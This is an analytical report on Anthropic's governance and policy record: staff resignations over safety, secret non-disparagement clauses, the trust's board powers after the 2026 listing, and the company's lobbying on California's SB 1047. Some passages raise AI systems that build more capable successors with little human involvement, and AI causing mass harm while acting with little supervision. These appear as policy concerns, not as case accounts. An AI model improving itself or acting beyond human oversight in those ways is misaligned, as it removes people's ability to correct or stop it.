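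*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the full thread in which Coxon resigned. Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself beyond human ability. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic, in his view, understood it well but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to build such AI first despite the risk. He called this "a hubristic gamble" that no private company should start on its own, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

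He told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it might in the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, and he thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners.

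The man whose resignation did so much harm to Anthropic's image also gave it one of its better endorsements. Unlike Leike when he chose between the two companies, he had worked at both. He also had no financial reason to flatter Anthropic, since he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. His two statements are consistent if "responsible" is a comparison in one and an absolute standard in the other. He thought Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI but not careful enough for what it was trying to build.

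Coxon's four months in pre-training were a short time in which to judge how a company handles safety, favourably or not. He also kept his OpenAI shares, which gave him a stake in Anthropic's main rival, although he was harder on OpenAI in the thread. At Stanford in November he called the shares "blood money" and admitted that he liked having them. A few days later, after people had ridiculed him online, he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

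Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, that staff really did believe AI could kill everyone, and that he personally put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clearly on track to have one. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* also quoted him as saying that the risk from present models was low. His concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement.

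Hubinger's percentage is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, so it has little value as a measurement. His admission about the plan matters more. Anthropic had hired Leike to work on this problem more than two years earlier, and the person leading its alignment science said publicly that the company had not solved it. The candour is admirable, and few companies would tolerate it from a senior employee, but the admission suggests that hiring leading safety researchers had not yet made the central danger manageable. Dario Amodei responded to Coxon with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

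### The break with the safety movement

Coxon's position hardened over the next two months. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic should refuse to do it and accused the company of planning to start as early as the following year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also attended. David Krueger of Evitable, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, doubted that the protest would sway Anthropic's staff and said some had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

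Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Fortune, 28 November) that people who worked on AI safety had been among Anthropic's closest allies for most of its history, but that some prominent ones openly broke with it in the run-up to the listing and came to see it as a threat. Adler told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

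Adler was reporting other people's opinions and did not say how many researchers he meant. The charge is also compatible with Coxon's praise, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be the most dangerous if it is likely to reach self-improving AI first. Critics who think this may accept that Anthropic's safety work is at least as good as OpenAI's, so pointing to the quality of its researchers does not answer them.

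An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to show that a developer could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Several former employees told her that the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei had played a part. These accounts support the popular story of Anthropic's origin more than the founders' own recollections did, but they describe a loss of trust and do not identify a particular unsafe act.

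Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew from a small group of researchers to more than 5,000 people. Most of its early staff had come from the AI safety community, and growing that much means hiring many people from outside it. These sources were anonymous, but their account is consistent with the pressure Sharma described under his own name.

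## Secret non-disparagement agreements and the powers of the trust

Two checks on whether Anthropic keeps its word were weaker than they looked. Former employees are among the few people who could tell the public that the company had broken its word, but in July 2024 it emerged that some had signed contracts that forbade them to criticise the company or even to mention that they had signed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company and elects part of its board, is supposed to be able to stop Anthropic from breaking its word. The trust has gained board seats since July 2024, but under the terms of the 2026 stock listing the founders have a say over the seat that gives it a majority.

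### How the secret agreements worked

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract clause that forbids a former employee from criticising the company. Employers often ask for one in return for severance pay. It usually covers true statements as well as false ones. The clause alone doesn't stop people from saying they signed it, and if they do, listeners know not to read anything into their silence.

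Anthropic's severance agreements barred those who signed from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed not to. Outsiders could therefore learn little from the silence of former staff. Even a handful of such agreements can cause this problem, because once outsiders learn that some exist, they have reason to doubt that a former employee's silence is voluntary, even if that person never signed one.

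OpenAI's agreements became public first, in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit papers barred departing staff for life from criticising it or acknowledging the restriction. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were most of what they owned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the provision should not have been there, and the company released former employees from the clauses. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic the same month, so Anthropic was benefiting from the comparison with OpenAI while its own former staff were bound by similar clauses.

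### The disclosure and Anthropic's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum used by much of the AI safety community, made Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements public in July 2024. He wrote that he knew of employees who had agreed not to criticise the company and to keep that agreement secret.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, answered him on the forum. He conceded that the company had routinely used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and that this conflicted with its mission. He said Anthropic had recently begun removing the terms from its standard agreements, that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clause against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also said Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity.

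The main difference from OpenAI is that people who refused Anthropic's terms gave up an extra payment, while those who refused OpenAI's risked losing pay for work they had already done. The long critique of Anthropic published in November 2025 describes the clauses as part of severance agreements and does not claim that shares were at stake. Anthropic therefore put less pressure on people to sign, but its agreements were just as secret, and that secrecy misled outsiders.

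McCandlish added that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Habryka replied that this seemed to him a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly said that nobody could mention the clause. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, then confirmed that his own contract was "very explicit" that he could not discuss the agreement's existence or terms. He saw no way he could be misreading it. Anthropic had released him by then, which he described as kind.

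Nanda's account is the best evidence in the dispute, because he was a party to the contract. It shows that McCandlish's description was wrong for at least one agreement. McCandlish had said only that "some" agreements were unclear, so his remark might have been accurate about others, but it was misleading because readers would naturally take it as an explanation of the secrecy. Whether he lied depends on what he knew. As a founder, he may never have read the company's severance papers, but he was answering a public accusation about this clause and could have checked first.

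His promise was also limited to people who wanted to raise concerns about safety, a restriction that received less attention. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff would have had to decide whether that counted as a safety concern, or ask for a release as Nanda did.

McCandlish's account suggests that Anthropic had started to revise its contracts before Habryka wrote, presumably because of the OpenAI scandal. His critics say that the company corrected itself only once it was caught. Both can be true, because changing the standard form helps future leavers but not people already bound, who would not know they could speak until someone told them. According to the 2025 critique, at least one employee had objected to the clause and the company refused to drop it. The employee is unnamed, so the claim is hard to weigh, but if it's true, Anthropic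 had heard the objection long before the public did.

### How many directors the trust elects

The trust has more direct power than former employees do because it can choose directors. Anthropic had said this power would grow, up to the promised majority of the board, based on both time and the amount of money the company raised.

The trust gained board seats slowly. In May 2024 it appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data software company Confluent, and a year later Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. At the end of 2025 its appointees held two of five seats. In early 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April, it said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, said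 the company had "kinda" kept its promise, which was due in September 2027.

His caution was justified, because the majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) analysed the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. The certificate, which Anthropic had amended in September, provided for seven directors. With one seat empty, the trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust had apparently been free to fill the seat all along, so it was at least partly responsible for losing its majority.

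The stock listing then changed who chooses the directors. Anthropic stated in its October prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors. That authority has limits, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarises an Associated Press report on the filing. The trust elects three directors alone and nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

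| Who fills the seven seats | Certificate of September 2026 | Terms of the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | 3 |
| Investors holding preferred shares | 1 | 0 |

The founders will also have the largest say over the three seats that shareholders elect, because a single Class F share gives them a majority of the votes. Investors no longer have a separate seat. Outside investors and the trust therefore lost influence over the board, and the founders gained it.

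Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder can elect most of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has thus used the trust's majority to justify putting a founder on the committee that can block an appointment to the seat the majority depends on.

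Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the company, told The Irish Times that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority, though he did not think they fundamentally altered how Anthropic is governed (*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). The trust nominates the fourth director, but neither it nor the founders can choose that director alone. The trust can therefore be sure of only three of seven votes, although Anthropic had promised it a majority.

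### Can the trust dismiss the chief executive?

The November 2025 critique argued that directors chosen by the trust might be unable to fire the chief executive. If so, the trust would have less formal power over Anthropic's chief executive than the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had over Altman. The author said this depended on the investors' rights agreement, a contract with investors that Anthropic had not published.

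The claim was plausible when he made it. Two directors out of five could not dismiss anyone. Even a future majority might have fallen short, because earlier versions of the certificate, as loops describes them, required either 61 per cent of the directors or the investors' own director to approve certain decisions, which were listed in a separate secret agreement. Three directors out of five is 60 per cent, and four out of seven is 57. Nobody outside the company could say whether dismissing the chief executive was on the list, but if it was, the trust's directors would have needed a vote from outside their group.

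The September 2026 certificate no longer contained that rule, although loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers. Neither the certificate nor the prospectus lets the trust dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concluded from the filing that the trust can act only through the directors it elects and removes.

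In an ordinary company the board hires and fires the chief executive, so the trust's power over Anthropic's chief executive depends on whether it can be sure of a board majority, which takes four votes on a full board of seven. The trust can replace any of its three directors who refuse to act, but it needs the founders' committee's agreement to remove the fourth. Dario Amodei's ability to break ties, if it survived the listing, would probably not help him in a vote on his own job because he would have a conflict of interest, but a tied vote would not dismiss him anyway.

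The four trust-appointed directors could fire the chief executive if they all agreed, so the critics' claim is too strong if it means they never could. The critics are right that the trust cannot count on removing him over the objections of the other founders, and the listing made this harder than it had been under the September certificate. Amodei also cannot direct the Class F share alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, as Libnanews reported from the final prospectus, so he would need at least three others on his side.

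OpenAI's experience suggests that even clear legal power may not be enough to remove a chief executive. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A trust that tried to remove Amodei would face much the same problem, because Anthropic's employees know him well and have their savings tied up in the company.

### What shareholders can change

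Anthropic did not publish what supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics argued from 2024 that the trust might therefore be powerless, since the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

According to loops, the certificate contains nothing that lets shareholders override the trustees. It allows the trust's special Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust itself agrees, along with a supermajority of several classes of stock. Since Anthropic had said that shareholders could override the trustees, loops inferred that this power must be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trust. That contract was still private in early October 2026, as was a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party and which might bind it to choose directors in particular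 ways. loops thought the company might publish both with the stock offering but wanted them at once, because the public has an interest in who controls increasingly capable AI.

This was a reasonable demand. Companies often keep this kind of agreement private, but they do not usually ask the public to rely on it. Anthropic had pointed to the trust since 2023 as evidence that it would put its mission ahead of profit, yet for three years nobody outside the company could read the contract that determined whether it would.

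According to the prospectus, some employees receive Class E shares, which carry no economic rights and vote only on certain limited matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, these employees can help the founders overrule the trust. The prospectus warns ordinary investors that they will generally be unable to change the result of any shareholder vote. This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to cut its spending on safety. It also means that the people best placed to overrule the trust are insiders, most of whom own a good deal of stock, although the trust exists to represent people who own none.

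The founders' power could last a long time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that they can keep it even after giving away 98 per cent of their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. Selling new stock does not dilute their power. The arrangement begins to end only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, and the trust, whose share has no expiry date, will have the most influence on the board.

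The trust is thus due to become powerful once most of the founders have left. If AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects, the hardest decisions about whether to release a dangerous model will come well before then.

### Who the trustees and their directors are

Only one of the first five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Paul Christiano, the trustee best known for research on aligning AI, left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Anthropic later added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Shah praised his combined background in law, governance and international affairs. Cuéllar had left by October 2026.

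Lichtenberg lists four trustees at that point, with one seat empty. Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them made a career in AI safety research, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the expertise the trust is meant to have. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

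The trustees could take expert advice, and a former central banker may resist pressure from a powerful company better than an alignment researcher would. But the trust's most important job would be to judge a technical dispute in which Anthropic's own scientists say a model is safe enough, and trustees without a technical background would rely heavily on those scientists.

Critics made a similar complaint about Hastings, saying they could find no evidence that he had a notable interest in the risk of an AI catastrophe. He may think about the subject more than he has said publicly. Anthropic later put Liddell and Narasimhan on the board's new safety and risk committee.

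The trustees cannot own Anthropic stock, but the directors they appoint can. Hastings holds 9,410 shares, according to Financial Express, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering. Liddell was considering a purchase of $3 million. These holdings and possible purchases are a reason not to assume that a director chosen by a disinterested trust is also disinterested, though directors usually hold stock and gains in a charitable fund go to charity.

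### Whether a stronger trust would be better

Fried's work gives a reason to doubt critics' general assumption that a more powerful trust would make the public safer. He and his co-authors describe a "Ben & Jerry's risk", as Fortune (2026) reported. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and his co-authors warn that such guardians may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they were appointed to achieve.

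Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors too, and neither voters nor customers can remove them. If they misjudged a risk, a power for founders and employees to overrule them might prevent a serious mistake. The comparison is limited, since a badly run ice cream mission does not endanger anyone, and the lack of an effective guardian would do much more harm at Anthropic. But because an override could be useful, a weak trust is not proof of bad faith. It is fairer to criticize the company for advertising an independent check and then giving itself ways around it that the public learned about late.

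The trust can also protect the company only if the directors are willing to act. They are free to do so because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, whereas a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. Other experts in the same report noted that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

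Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, was more confident. He told The Irish Times that the company would put safety ahead of profit when it had to choose. His inside experience gives his view some weight, but he was predicting what Anthropic's leaders would choose, and the trust was supposed to matter if they chose profit over safety.

### New powers over the safety policy

The trust gained some power in April 2026, when Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to let the trust request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, in which it estimates the dangers of all its released models. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it selects and must brief the trust regularly.

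These rights address a weakness, since trustees who learn about a dangerous model only after its release can do little about it. Some Anthropic staff had reportedly been unsure how much the trust knew or could do. A review requested by the trustees would also give them a second opinion on technical questions where they might otherwise have to accept the company's word.

The trust can reject a reviewer, but Anthropic chooses the candidates. The company's summary of the change mentions no power to delay a release during a review, so the trust would still have to work through the board. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy that grants these rights, and it revised the policy again four weeks later to change its threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

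The certificate of incorporation is harder to change. It already entitled the trust to advance notice of some major events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the sale of a majority of the company's shares.

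## Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly made policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a legal requirement. Scott Wiener, the state senator for San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. Anthropic was the only major AI company to offer conditional support, but its conditions would have removed most of the state's power to act before a disaster. Although Wiener accepted many of them, Anthropic still did not formally endorse the amended bill.

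Critics often cite Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047 as evidence that the company works against the rules its own principles call for. Anthropic's two letters on the bill and its successive versions are public, so anyone can check most of the critics' claims.

### What the bill required before August 2024

Anthropic's first letter addressed the 3 July 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations using over $100 million of computing power, and to large modifications of such models.

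SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included equally severe harm caused by an AI system acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP). The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm. It also had to identify the tests that would show this, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer had further duties:

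- to be able to shut the model down completely
- to keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk
- to report safety incidents within 72 hours
- to certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury
- to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028

The bill would also require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to publish uniform prices and to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model, a "know-your-customer" rule. It would protect employees and contractors who reported dangers to the state. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue safety guidance, review the annual certificates and advise the Attorney General about violations.

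From 2026 the Attorney General could seek a penalty without showing that anyone had been harmed. The dispute was mostly about this kind of power, known as pre-harm enforcement. The penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. A judge could order a model to be stopped, shut down or deleted only after harm had occurred or when the risk was imminent.

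The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered these demands modest. In its June analysis, it wrote that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do and that the bill did not create a licensing regime. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1. The sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a non-profit focused on catastrophic AI risks. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet.

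### Anthropic's argument for deterrence

On 23 July Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's work on state and local policy, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In the letter, headed "Support if amended", Anthropic (2024) opposed the bill as it stood but offered to support it if the committee made all the company's proposed changes. Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the bill if the committee made only some of them.

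Anthropic shared the concern of the bill's supporters about catastrophic risks. It wrote that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks and that regulation should supply those incentives. It also thought every frontier developer should have a plan like the bill's safety and security protocols (SSPs), be honest with the public about how it worked, and have a reason to make it effective. It called these ideas the bill's "safety core" and compared SSPs to its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

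Anthropic objected to the state judging the content of safety plans before anything had gone wrong. It argued that this might suit a mature industry, but that nobody yet knew the best practices for AI safety. It noted that its own leaders, including Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the RSP and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It warned that state officials with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and that their rules could lock the whole industry into poor methods.

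Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A developer would have to write and publish an SSP but could decide what went into it. If the plan fell short of best practice and materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts rightly don't blame a laptop's maker when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it. It said an AI developer has a duty to look into such uses and take reasonable steps against them, because it can train its system to refuse to help.

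Liability of this kind can change behaviour even if no official knows the right safety test in advance. It works best on a company that believes a disaster is possible and has enough money to fear paying for one. Anthropic told Wicks that its approach should appeal to sceptics, who "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", though at their own peril. An AI safety researcher who analysed the letter found this line jaw-dropping. It does expose a weakness, because developers who doubt the danger will take the fewest precautions, and the public shares the peril. A catastrophe might also cause far more damage than the developer could pay for, and a lawsuit would then threaten it with nothing worse than bankruptcy.

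The proposal also fits badly with *Core views*, in which Anthropic had pledged to act on the assumption that AI might prove nearly impossible to control. If AI does prove that hard to control, the first catastrophe may be too large to learn from, and a court case afterwards would come too late.

Amodei had asked for more in July 2023, when he told the Senate that legislation should require tests and audits at regular points during training and require models to meet set standards before release. A year later Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough to set such standards. It may have learned this from trying to apply the RSP, as it implied, but it did not tell Wicks that its position had changed.

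### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic's largest request was that the state be allowed to act before harm occurred only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement an SSP, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to the public. The company also wanted to eliminate the Frontier Model Division, because its broad and vague mandate might harm startups and independent developers as well as the big labs.

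The other requests were narrower. Anthropic called the pricing rules irrelevant to safety and wrote that the know-your-customer rules duplicated federal ones. It suggested allowing 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, saying the shorter deadline would distract the people handling it. It wanted the whistleblower rules to cover only false statements and breaches of the SSP, arguing that broader wording could encourage leaks of company secrets for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. It also asked to drop the rules for contractors, which it said might reach anyone from data labellers to food vendors.

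The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked the "bulk" of these proposals but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement entirely. He amended the bill on 15 August and said he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Amodei called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that issues remained, such as know-your-customer rules, short reporting deadlines and overly broad whistleblower protection. The November 2025 critique of Anthropic called this misleading. By its count, the bill fully met five of the company's requests and partly met three, and only the request on the reporting deadline went unmet.

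The table below compares all fifteen requests with the final text of the bill, which the California Legislature passed a week after Amodei wrote. It also draws on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary of the amendments by Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome in the amended bill | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Limit action before harm to three grounds | Partly. Large penalties need harm or imminent risk, but court orders do not | California Legislature, section 22606 |
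| Count the quality of the SSP when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes | California Legislature, section 22606 |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly. An existing agency takes over three of its powers | Calvin |
| Drop the uniform pricing rules | Yes | Calvin |
| Drop the know-your-customer rules | No | California Legislature, section 22604 |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the SSP | No | California Legislature, section 22607 |
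| Drop the whistleblower rules for contractors | Partly. Contractors can rely on the developer's reporting channel but still may not retaliate | California Legislature, section 22607 |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No. The limit stays at 72 hours | California Legislature, section 22603 |
| Ask for less precise and repeatable test plans | Partly. Developers record the specific tests before release, not before training | Calvin |
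| Let outsiders test a model before the developer has assessed it | Yes | California Legislature, section 22603 |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yes | Calvin |
| Exclude authorised military use and delete the catch-all category of harm | Mostly no. The catch-all stays, with an exemption for conflicts with federal contracts | California Legislature, sections 22602 and 22603 |
| Publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the new agency | Mostly yes. The Attorney General can also ask for the full text | California Legislature, section 22603 |
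| Cover a modified model only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly. The $10 million limit is there but not the 10 per cent | California Legislature, section 22602 |
| Require "full securing" of a model's weights instead of deletion | Mostly yes. The bill no longer names deletion as a remedy | Calvin |

Six of Anthropic's requests succeeded wholly or mostly, five succeeded in part and four failed wholly or mostly. Anthropic is right in its narrower dispute with the 2025 critique. The know-your-customer section survived almost intact. So did the broad grounds for whistleblowing, which still covered an employee who reported a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic exaggerated slightly when it wrote that the bill had not addressed its whistleblower concerns at all, since Wiener had eased the burden on contractors. It gave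 its three unmet requests only as examples, and could also have listed the catch-all category of harm.

"Halfway" is fair as a count but understates how much Anthropic gained. Its main complaint was that the state could impose large penalties on a company that had harmed nobody, and the amended bill no longer allowed that for breaches of the main safety duties. Where there was no harm, the state could seek only smaller penalties, against cloud providers and auditors and for mistreatment of whistleblowers.

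But the amendments made the bill stricter in two ways. The duty to hire an outside auditor now began in 2026 instead of 2028, and auditors had to follow binding rules for their work. The July text had allowed court orders only after harm or an imminent risk, and the final text dropped that condition. Amodei complained that the Attorney General "retains" broad authority to seek orders before harm, but much of that authority was new. Calvin said the change matched the bill to ordinary California law, under which a judge grants an order only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury.

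### A careless developer under three versions of the bill

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model and releases it after careless tests. Its staff ask the model a few questions about biological weapons, get harmless answers and stop. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody knows whether the model could help make a weapon. What the state can do depends on the version of the bill and on whether the company's plan was careless or its staff followed the plan carelessly.

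| Version | The SSP itself asks only for weak tests | The SSP asks for good tests, but staff skip them |
|---|---|---|
| Original, July 2024 | Penalty of up to $20 million | Penalty of up to $20 million |
| Anthropic's proposal | No action unless a catastrophe is imminent | State can act, because the company did not implement its SSP |
| Final, August 2024 | No large penalty yet, but a judge can order the company to stop | No large penalty yet, but a judge can order the company to stop |

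Under the original version, the Attorney General would have argued in the first case that the plan never gave reasonable assurance, and in the second that the company had ignored its own plan. Either violation could have brought the 10 per cent penalty. But he could not have had the model withdrawn unless there was harm or an imminent risk.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a cautious company that wrote an ambitious safety plan would take on more legal risk before any harm occurred than a careless one with a thin plan. A company that promised good tests and skipped them would face action at once, and falsely claiming in public to have run them would be a second ground for action. A company that promised very little and kept its word would be safe from the state until a catastrophe was imminent or had happened, and the weakness of its plan would count against it only in a lawsuit afterwards. Publishing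 the plans would offset this a little, because outsiders could see how thin a plan was. Amodei acknowledged the problem in August, telling Newsom that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval.

The final bill closed this gap with a general duty to take reasonable care, which covered both the tests in the plan and whether staff followed it. The Attorney General could ask a judge to stop the careless company, but he would have to show a threat of irreparable injury, which would be difficult if nobody knew what the model could do. From 2026, an auditor would report each year on whether the company had complied, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the report. If the model later caused a death, the company would owe penalties as well as damages.

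Anthropic mainly argued that officials should not write detailed safety rules in a new field. This argument has less force against the final bill than against an agency that sets standards, because the bill's duty of reasonable care does not depend on such rules. Courts already apply that duty to activities with no settled rules. The argument still has some force, because a company cannot know in advance what a court will find reasonable when experts disagree.

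### Which criticisms hold

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, made the best-known attack on the July letter. He said Anthropic was trying to gut the proposed regulator and prevent enforcement until after a catastrophe, which was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". He was right about the regulator, because Anthropic wanted to abolish the new division and leave another agency with only the power to raise the size threshold, which would exempt more models.

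The second part leaves out the three grounds on which the state could still act early. The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration is also loose. That agency approves medicines before companies can sell them, but even the original bill did not require approval before a model's release. Anthropic's proposal was closer to letting each drug company design its own trials and then holding the company to that design.

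The 2025 critique went further and claimed that Anthropic had opposed all pre-harm enforcement and the requirement to develop SSPs. Anthropic's letter contradicts both claims. It said that developers of models costing more than $100 million "should be required to establish and publish an SSP", and it listed failure to implement one among the grounds for early action.

Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion. The summary of its proposal limited early enforcement to making sure that companies published their plans and did not misrepresent them. Failure to implement a plan was mentioned only in the detailed list that followed, so someone who read the summary alone would think the proposal weaker than it was.

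The critique also faulted Anthropic for opposing audits of whether companies followed their own plans. In its letter, Anthropic did not ask to remove the audits that the July bill already required. But its three grounds did not include failure to hire an auditor, so its proposal would have left the state with little means of enforcing that duty before harm occurred. In August, Amodei complained about the agency that would regulate auditors and the scope of their work, but he also listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable.

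Anthropic wanted to narrow the bill's whistleblower protections, though critics similarly claimed that it wanted to remove them. Under its proposal, the bill would still have protected an employee who reported that the company had broken its SSP. One who reported that the model was dangerous even though the company had followed its SSP would have had to rely on existing labour law. The bill would also have stopped developers from using employment terms to keep staff from warning the state. In the same month that it asked to limit these protections, Anthropic admitted to secret clauses that forbade some former employees to criticise it. No evidence connects the two, and its stated worry about leaks is an ordinary one for a company. But the request would have weakened a safeguard against companies silencing their staff, as Anthropic's own contracts had done.

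Critics also said Anthropic opposed the know-your-customer rules to benefit Amazon, a major investor that sells cloud computing, arguing that the rules would hardly have affected Anthropic itself. The suspicion has some basis, because the rules would have applied to companies that operate large computing clusters. But Anthropic gave a public reason for its request, and its opposition doesn't prove that Amazon asked for it.

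The critique called it ridiculous to suggest that the bill could harm startups, since it covered only models costing over $100 million. This was true of new models. But the July text also covered modified versions of those models if the modification used enough computing power, whatever it cost, and the Frontier Model Division could have changed the computing threshold from 2027. The bill might eventually have covered a smaller company that adapted someone else's model. The final text removed this risk by adding the $10 million minimum, so Anthropic had found a real flaw here and helped to fix it.

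### Tegmark's procedural charge and the alleged staff pressure

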